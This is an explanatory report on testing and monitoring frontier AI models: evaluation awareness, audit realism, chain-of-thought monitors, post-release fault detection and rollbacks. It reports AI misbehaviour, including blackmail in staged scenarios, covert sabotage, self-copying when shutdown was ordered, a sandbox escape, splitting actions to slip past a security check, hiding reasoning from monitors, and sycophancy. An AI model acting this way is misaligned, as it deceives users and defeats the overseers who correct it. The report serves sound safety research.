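The usual score for this task is AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of Needham's nine frontier models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

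Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. The twelve models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The scores aren't directly comparable with Needham's because the transcripts differ. They also depend on which model wrote the real conversations, since every model judged those written by Claude more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The choice of conversations can therefore change which model appears most aware.

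Williams and colleagues found a much sharper contrast between OpenAI's usual tests and actual ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and separate copies of it acted as the detector. The researchers also looked for two signs of awareness in the model's reasoning.

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
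| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80%, in alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers how others oversee or grade the model | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it got wrong often involved people trying out ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork. Deployment simulation brought all three measures to within 2.6 times their real-world levels.

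Detection figures like these are probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of awareness, because the detector had the whole transcript and a direct question to answer. A model in the middle of a task has seen only part of the transcript, and nobody has asked it to consider whether it is being tested.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found that their internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal poorly predicted which outputs contained one.

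Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). During Anthropic's checks before release, some descriptions indicated that Opus suspected it was being tested when it had not said so. These descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when the researchers made a test more realistic. The method sometimes invents details, and only Anthropic can apply it to Claude.

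### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does no harm to the result if the model would have acted the same way in any case. Suppose that a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Suppose too that it misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. Then

misbehaviour in tests = 1% × 1% = 0.01%

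misbehaviour in real use = 94.62% × 1% ≈ 0.95%

The tests would understate the rate of misbehaviour about 95-fold. If the model misbehaved in 1% of situations regardless of whether it classified them as tests, the rate would be 1% both in tests and in real use, and its accuracy at identifying tests would not matter.

Models that say they suspect they are being tested often behave more safely, but this alone doesn't show that the suspicion is the cause. An obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers have to change it while keeping the situation the same.

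In Anthropic's tests with the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone under ordinary conditions. Lynch and colleagues report that the blackmail rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes similar work by Anthropic in which suppressing test awareness made the same model more likely to misbehave in some other staged scenarios.

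Altering a network's internal activity can also disturb things the researchers did not intend to change. Heidari and colleagues found that making too large a change produced empty or broken replies. But an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), makes the blackmail result easier to believe. They trained a model to behave differently in tests than with real users. When they adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it normally did with real users.

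Other results are weaker or point the other way. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that a reasoning model's statements about being in a test had little effect on what it did. A model may make such a statement after it has already reached an answer, in which case the statement would be little evidence of what caused the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of several models in which the effect of test awareness varied in size and direction. It also cites a study in which adding or removing thoughts about tests changed how often a model acted covertly.

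A model that recognises a simulation could even behave worse, if it concludes that its actions there have no real consequences. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The rates are too close, and the runs too few, to show whether suspicion made a difference.

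Recognising a test changes how some models behave in some scenarios, and nobody can yet predict which. This makes good scores harder to interpret than bad ones. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and the research group Apollo that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

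### Making audits more realistic

Petri 2.0 includes a filter meant to reduce suspicion, which checks the auditor's messages and sends them back for rewriting if they seem implausible. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, for example by adding varied names and places and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. For Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. A cut of that size would lower a rate of 40% of transcripts to about 21%.

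As a side effect of the changes, some models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that models sometimes missed the better-hidden opportunities. A lower score could therefore mean that a model had failed to notice an opportunity rather than chosen not to act on it.

Anthropic distinguishes between clues that a scenario is a test which the tester can avoid, such as inconsistent tool results, and clues that belong to the scenario itself, such as unusual authority or access to secrets. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, shows how much the second kind matters. It gave Petri's auditor a tool for writing more natural user messages. The individual messages became more convincing, but the full transcripts were no harder to tell from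 real ones, because the harmful subject matter and the unnatural shape of the conversations still showed that they were tests.

Audits of coding agents have improved more, because evaluators can use parts of the real product. Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs the target model with the same system prompt and surrounding software that it has in real use. To measure realism, Anthropic shows a judge one audit transcript and one real transcript, and counts how often the judge mistakes the audit for the real one. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code made the judge mistake audits for real transcripts more often.

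### Are the scenarios too contrived?

For more than a year, critics dismissed staged misbehaviour as too artificial to predict anything about the real world, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. The staging does affect the results. In Anthropic's whistleblowing tests, models were much less likely to report wrongdoing when the system prompt did not encourage them to act independently. The agent in the sabotage scenario starts with two months of invented project history, a moral objection and a manager who has overruled it, a combination few real agents will encounter.

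This is a strong objection to treating the rates as forecasts. GPT-5.5 altered records in 13 of 20 runs of one fraud scenario, but this doesn't mean it would help 65% of dishonest founders. Lynch and colleagues offer their figures only as rough guides to how often a behaviour arises in the scenarios they built. They use the scenarios to find failures that developers can then measure and guard against. A scenario can be unusual and still serve that purpose if something like it could happen to a real agent.

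The incidents of summer 2026 weakened the claim that such behaviour occurs only in simulations. During AISI's tests, for example, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But the models were mostly trying to complete a hacking task, so the incidents support AISI's findings about cheating more directly than they support the blackmail or fraud scenarios.

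Of the real incidents that Lynch and colleagues mention, the closest to the blackmail scenario involved an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a free charting library, rejected the agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force them to change their mind. Lynch and colleagues built a new scenario around a similar agent and added an instruction to shut down. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded by secretly copying its own memory files.

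## Finding unexpected behaviour during internal use and after release

Evaluators work hard to make staged scenarios look real, but ordinary use provides real situations without that effort. A developer's own staff usually get a new model before anyone else and use it for tasks that no evaluator chose. After release, customers use it for many more. But it is hard to notice a failure among all this activity and to act on it before it does much harm.

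### A pause during internal use

The OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one case it had conflicting instructions about where to post its results, followed the wrong ones, and got out of its sandbox to publish the results. In another, a security check blocked one of its actions, so it split the action into pieces that the check did not detect. It told the user what it was doing.

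Many safeguards check one action at a time, and in this case each action looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI concluded that a monitor for long tasks also has to assess where the whole sequence of actions is leading.

The company withdrew access to the model, rebuilt its safeguards and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better, because the company had found that its models got worse at this as a task went on. A new monitor now reads the whole sequence of actions so far and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

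To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

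In *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), an engineer with decades of experience in checking computer chips and self-driving vehicles argues that replaying known incidents is a narrow test. The engineer would first map the conditions under which instructions can conflict, then test across the full range. For example, an instruction might come from the developer, the task's own documents or untrusted text. The action might be reversible or not, and the conflict might arise early, midway or late in the task. That makes 18 combinations, and the publishing incident belongs to only one of them. The engineer also wants a judge separate from the monitor to decide what counts as a miss, since a monitor can't report the failures it overlooks.

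The same critique argues that the publishing incident is harder to excuse as unforeseeable because the model broke a rule that OpenAI had already written down. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, says that an explicit instruction from the developer outranks one in a task's documents, and that a model should ask before taking an irreversible step. OpenAI's public test suite has 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions prevail, but none for the clause on instructions that reach the model through its tools and none for asking first. OpenAI says it measures the behaviour of agents with internal evaluations, so the public count doesn't prove that nobody tested these rules. But the internal evaluations missed the failure too.

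### Clues from unhappy users

After a release, a developer has far more conversations than its staff could ever read, and no list of what might be wrong with them. Sheahan describes a method that OpenAI tried in early 2026, which uses people's reactions to decide where to look:

1. A judge model searches past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. It reads only those whose users allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models.
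2. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. It quotes its evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7.
3. Models group the diagnoses and summarise them, so that researchers see recurring faults as well as single complaints.

In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without specifying whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT assumed that it should and offered no backup, and the user later reported losing everything. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background, although it could not work in the background. Some faults would look harmless in any single message. For example, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking permission to continue, until the user told it to stop.

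Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec. This makes them a good place to look, but a search confined to them would probably miss most breaches. If a fraction f of all conversations turn sour, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a breach, then

share of breaches found in sour conversations = 2f ÷ (1 + f)

If 10% of conversations go badly, they include 18% of the conversations with breaches. They would include half only if a third of all conversations went badly.

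In one of Sheahan's two checks of the method, the judges reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only the text of conversations. For instance, they found that GPT-5's faults more often involved tone, which matches public complaints that it was less warm than GPT-4o. This is reassuring, but faults that users are already discussing on social media are the easiest to find.

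For the other check, human experts labelled a set of conversations, and Sheahan compared their labels with the judges' ratings. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, both at rating severity and on F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real faults the judge finds. Sheahan infers that o1, a frontier model only a year or so earlier, was not good enough for this kind of audit. The set had a higher rate of bad behaviour than ordinary traffic, so a larger share of a judge's flags would be false alarms in real use.

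User complaints are unlikely to reveal behaviour that leaves users content. A sycophantic model may even improve their mood. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI had to withdraw that update. Calculator hacking also gives users no obvious reason to complain, because they still get a usable answer.

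The harm may also fall on someone outside the conversation. One user asked ChatGPT to polish a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge examined the conversation only because the pleas for money sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

Sheahan treats users' mood as a guide to where to look for failures, not as something to optimise. A developer that rewarded a model for keeping users happy could end up with just as many failures but fewer complaints about them.

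### Reading an agent's reasoning

Because an agent may work for hours before any user reacts to it, developers also have monitors read its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this should work because the text can be part of how the model reaches its decision, whereas an explanation written afterwards might only be meant to please. For example, a command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or destroying evidence, but the agent's reasoning may reveal which it is doing. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs.

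OpenAI has used such monitors on its own staff's coding agents. IT Brief Australia summarises results that the company published in March 2026, after five months and tens of millions of sessions. The monitor reads the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. It raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at a moderate level, many of them from staff deliberately provoking the agents. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read them all.

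It is much less clear how many problems the monitor missed. It flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but a reader of the post *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that staff reports are a weak test. Employees report only what they happen to notice, so the comparison would not reveal misbehaviour hidden well enough to escape both them and the monitor. A better check would be to plant known misbehaviour in some sessions and count how much of it the monitor finds, although even this would cover only the kinds that somebody has thought of.

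Monitors covered more than 99.9% of the coding traffic in March, and the traffic they missed came mostly from unusual or local set-ups. But they did not cover the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### The alarm that did not sound

After the attack, OpenAI ran its monitoring system over the records. OpenAI reports that the system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

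This claim describes the system in late August, after OpenAI had spent weeks studying what the agents did. The company acknowledges that it used hindsight to make the monitors in its retrospective reviews better at finding these particular behaviours. Running the early July monitor unchanged would be a fairer test. Still, the agents were so frank that a fairly ordinary monitor might have done well. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning.

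A test on a known attack also doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every session would have passed it. False alarms are a particular problem in a test like ExploitGym, where even an honest attempt involves a lot of reasoning about exploits. OpenAI says that the filters it uses to block dangerous cybersecurity requests from customers would have flagged the agents' replies as unsafe. But filters of this kind also flag work on the assigned task. To be useful during the test, a monitor has to tell an attack on the practice target from an attack on another company.

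Counting alerts can also mislead, because the total can stay steady while serious cases increase. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

Monitoring also depends on staff acting on alerts. On-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and Axios reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way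 to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

An hour or so would have been quick enough in July, if the monitor really would have given a day's warning. But under the rule, each false alarm that staff can't resolve in time stops an experiment, which will create pressure to make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately cautious, and has since adjusted them to interrupt people less. It says this didn't weaken them, but it can check that only against failures it knows about.

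OpenAI has also expanded its use of reasoning monitors. It now requires them on all training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in GPT-6 Astra's class, it requires them on every use with tools.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

OpenAI extended its monitoring just as its models' reasoning became less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. By September, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company was reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could read Astra.

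One of the measures behind this is controllability, a model's ability to change what it writes in its reasoning when told to. Forkast gives scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. A high score is a concern because a model with that much control over its reasoning text can also keep things out of it. In one OpenAI test, telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

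OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the evidence of Astra evading its monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to. The company has found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking text. It therefore thinks the danger may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which the model can do without writing much down. On a hard problem, Astra would still have to write out its reasoning, where a monitor could read it. This will become less true as models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning.

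Observers disagree about why Astra reveals less of its reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm over recurrent depth, a design that passes information through some of the network's layers repeatedly before the model writes its next word. They fear this moves part of the reasoning out of the text. But Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, argues that reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before each word, as a larger network also does, and a model that computes more per word may need fewer written steps.

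If Raschka is right, avoiding recurrent depth would not solve the problem, so it is worse than critics of that design suppose. Developers have been making networks larger for years and are unlikely to stop. It would make more sense to measure the effect whatever its source, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to do this. Opaque serial depth is an indirect measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

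The finding about Hugging Face therefore may not apply to newer models, because it concerns agents that wrote down nearly everything, including their doubts. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Pachocki saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", even though it remains OpenAI's main bet.

The engineer who criticised the replay test suggests using models' readable reasoning while it is still available. Researchers could study how models justify violations, and add the situations in which these occur to their tests. They could also record what share of its violations each new model announces. A fall in that share would be a sign that the monitors were becoming less useful. To count the unannounced violations, though, a developer needs another way to detect them, such as records that an agent can't alter.

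### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI concludes from its experience with its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model might do. It therefore recommends that a developer give a model to a few people first, watch closely, stay ready to pause, and fix the problems found at each stage before moving to the next.

The strengths and limits of this approach both follow from simple arithmetic:

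harm done = failures before the developer responds × harm from each failure

Gradual release reduces the number of failures. Suppose a model goes wrong once in 10,000 sessions. If staff run 50,000 sessions before release, about five will fail, and the developer can investigate them. If the model instead went straight to customers who ran ten million sessions a day, about a thousand would fail on the first day. This is a strong argument for starting with few users, and critics of OpenAI mostly don't dispute it.

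Those 50,000 sessions would almost certainly not reveal a failure that happens once in ten million sessions, so customers will probably encounter it first. Even a very careful developer can't learn from a failure until it has happened at least once. That is acceptable when the failure is a deleted spreadsheet, but not when it is a successful attack on a hospital or a model copying itself somewhere its developer can't reach.

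Harm from internal use can spread outside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. In the milder publishing incident, the model only gave away a useful idea, but OpenAI still could not reverse the effects. The company quickly closed the model's submission to a public contest, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

Critics also doubt that OpenAI learns the right lessons. The newsletter thezvi praises the company for pausing its long-running model and describing the episode candidly, but objects that the new safeguards mostly catch attempts to get round restrictions and do little to remove the model's inclination to try. On this view, gradual release is valuable when incidents lead a developer to the underlying problem, but dangerous if the developer only patches each one. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, complains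 more broadly that the industry deals with such problems by "afterthought, rather than forethought".

Considerable evidence supports these critics. In OpenAI's March results, one coding agent hid suspicious content and split up a task so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them. Within a few months, the long-running model was getting past a security check in much the same way.

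OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. By then, it had been using the new monitor on that model for several weeks. So one group inside the company was watching a persistent model for attempts to escape its restrictions while another was running persistent models on hacking tasks without such a monitor.

Yet the Hugging Face attack also came after a warning, the message board that one of OpenAI's teams noticed in May. Had OpenAI stopped to investigate it, gradual exposure would have worked much as its supporters say it should. Milder, related failures may often appear before severe ones, though this isn't guaranteed, and a developer that takes them seriously can sometimes avoid the first severe failure altogether. As thezvi remarks, developers have been lucky to get such open warnings, and they will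 probably get fewer from models that write down less of their reasoning.

Some failures would be unacceptable even once, so developers need protections that work against failures no one has seen before. They can isolate the model properly, withhold permissions it doesn't need, and give a monitor the power to stop it. They can also slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release while it strengthened its research systems. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, which the company said had significantly hindered its research.

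## What changes when one company runs the model for everyone

OpenAI could pause its long-running model because it held every copy. A developer keeps much of that control over a closed model after release. Central control could make unpredictable behaviour harder to manage, because one mistake can reach every customer at once and customers can't see what changed. But it also lets the developer withdraw a faulty version from all of them.

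### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

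The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed a combined effect.

OpenAI also tested the combined model, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. But such tests measure, among other things, the thumbs-up rate, the same signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would probably get more approval in the test too, so the flattery could easily look like an improvement.

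No test before launch specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on the harm a malicious user might do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

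OpenAI monitored early use for two days after the launch. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday, four days after the rollout began, it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. That is fast for a product with so many users, but a rollback can't undo decisions people made on the model's advice.

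OpenAI could have limited the update to 1% of its users, or about 5 million people a week, while it investigated the testers' unease. The scale of the failure was therefore due as much to a poor launch decision as to central control. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well. It also admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

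### Faults that took weeks to find

A company can't start a rollback until it knows that something is wrong. Anthropic took much longer to find out in August 2025, when faults in its servers and software made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs:

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
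- **Stray characters.** From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code.
- **Missing words.** At about the same time, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. Claude sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

None of this involved retraining Claude, so a customer who had insisted on the same version of the model would still have had the faults. Once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, it was likely to send that user's next messages there too, so some people had a much worse month than the averages suggest. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that said only that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

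Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. These rules make Anthropic's control of the logs less useful for finding faults, but most users would probably not want Anthropic to drop the rules.

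Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time with the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes. The company reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, to shorten waiting times. It introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. It also told Claude to limit most final replies to 100 words.

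The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many staff were not using the exact version customers had, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions even when Anthropic tested the public version. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, but it lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

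| Fault | Dates | Days until the company began to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24–28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's replies | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted in Claude Code | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 |
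| Instruction to be brief in Claude Code | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 |

Most of this time went into noticing a fault and finding its cause or, for the reduced reasoning, accepting that customers disliked the change. Central control speeds up only the last step, releasing the fix, and it can make a fault harder to diagnose, because a company that makes many changes at once for millions of people gets a confusing mixture of complaints.

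### Changes that nobody announced

Customers who suspect that a model has changed usually have only its replies as evidence. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

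An earlier version of the study had used only prime numbers, and many people took it as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that version, disputes this with a further test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, in which the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On a test made up entirely of primes, this switch looks like a collapse in ability. The critique also found that the study had marked the June version's code as failing when the model added ordinary text around it, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

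The later version of the study addresses part of this objection, since half of its 1,000 numbers are composite. The June model classified about 99% of the 1,000 as composite, which explains its score of close to 50%, but the March model did much better than guessing. The critique probably got a different result because it used composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Roughly four-fifths of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March model could apparently recognise these easier cases.

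Even so, much of the drop came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The critique is therefore right that a change in behaviour need not mean a loss of capability. But that distinction does little to help a business whose product depended on the old behaviour, a point also made in the critique.

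Customers could choose between the March and June versions because OpenAI offered both under separate names, though it kept old versions for only a few months. Other model names point to whatever version is current. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI provides so that developers can try the model used in ChatGPT. In each of 14 scenarios, another AI played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns. In August 2025, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October, the ratio under the same name had roughly reversed.

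The August results came from another project's run of the same scenarios, so a difference in method might have contributed. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, which makes a real change in GPT-5 much more likely. The change was an improvement, but the people who benefited from it had no way to choose it. A researcher who published the August result would have been describing a model that no longer existed.

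The same study found large differences between ChatGPT and the API that most researchers use. GPT-4o directed users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. An outsider who monitors only the API may therefore miss how the model behaves for most users.

### Statistical tests for a changed model

A model's replies vary even when nothing has changed, so comparing one old reply with one new reply shows very little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two whole sets of replies to the same prompts. They define the similarity of two replies as the number of positions at which both have the same token, and calculate

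distance = similarity within the old set + similarity within the new set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two replies match at 20 positions on average if they come from the same set, and at 17 if they come from different sets. The distance is then 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers pool the replies, split them at random into two new sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of at least 6, they conclude that the model has changed.

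With about ten replies per prompt, the test typically caught 77.4% of deliberately altered models. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, 11 differed detectably from the weights Meta had published. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test could rarely detect quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money) in smaller models, and that it raised false alarms when two companies ran the same model with different software.

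Gao's test is too expensive to run constantly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper one for services that reveal next-token probabilities. They sent just the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and looked for sudden shifts in the average probabilities. In controlled trials, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

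The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. None were in OpenAI's 19 services, which they monitored for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate, those services would have had about six, with about a 0.3% chance of none, so they were probably more stable than most. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models hosted by other companies. The researchers had asked two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, about earlier suspected changes, but both declined to give details.

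Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, revealed token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they detect changes to a model without those probabilities. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses, to its minimum. A tied prompt then produces sometimes one token and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Over 23 days, they detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. In one case, the provider's public log confirmed that it had replaced the model with an entirely different one.

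This method has trouble with models that hide their reasoning, because the first visible token may come long after the first one the model generates. More importantly, all three tests can detect a change without showing whether it matters. An update that doubles the rate of dangerous advice and one that makes the servers run faster could produce similar results.

A customer has to measure the model's behaviour to find out what changed, and small differences are easy to misread. If a model misbehaves in 4 of 1,000 replies one month and in 9 of 1,000 the next, chance could easily explain the rise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends first comparing an unchanged model with itself to see how much its results vary. The paper also describes a small open-weight model trained on varying shares of subtly harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned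 before answering, its behaviour on the tests looked normal until the training data was 90% harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A provider that cuts reasoning to save time or money, without changing the weights, could expose a problem that earlier tests had missed.

### When many businesses share the same faults

A human employee's blind spot usually affects one employer. If thousands of businesses use the same model, they can all make the same mistake about the same person. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms choosing at random, the share of applicants whom every firm rejects would be

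0.75^20 ≈ 0.3%

If all 20 firms use the same model for the same job, they all reject the same 75% of applicants. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews. Some of these people were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the figure doesn't measure error alone. But it does show that using different models made the firms' decisions only partly independent.

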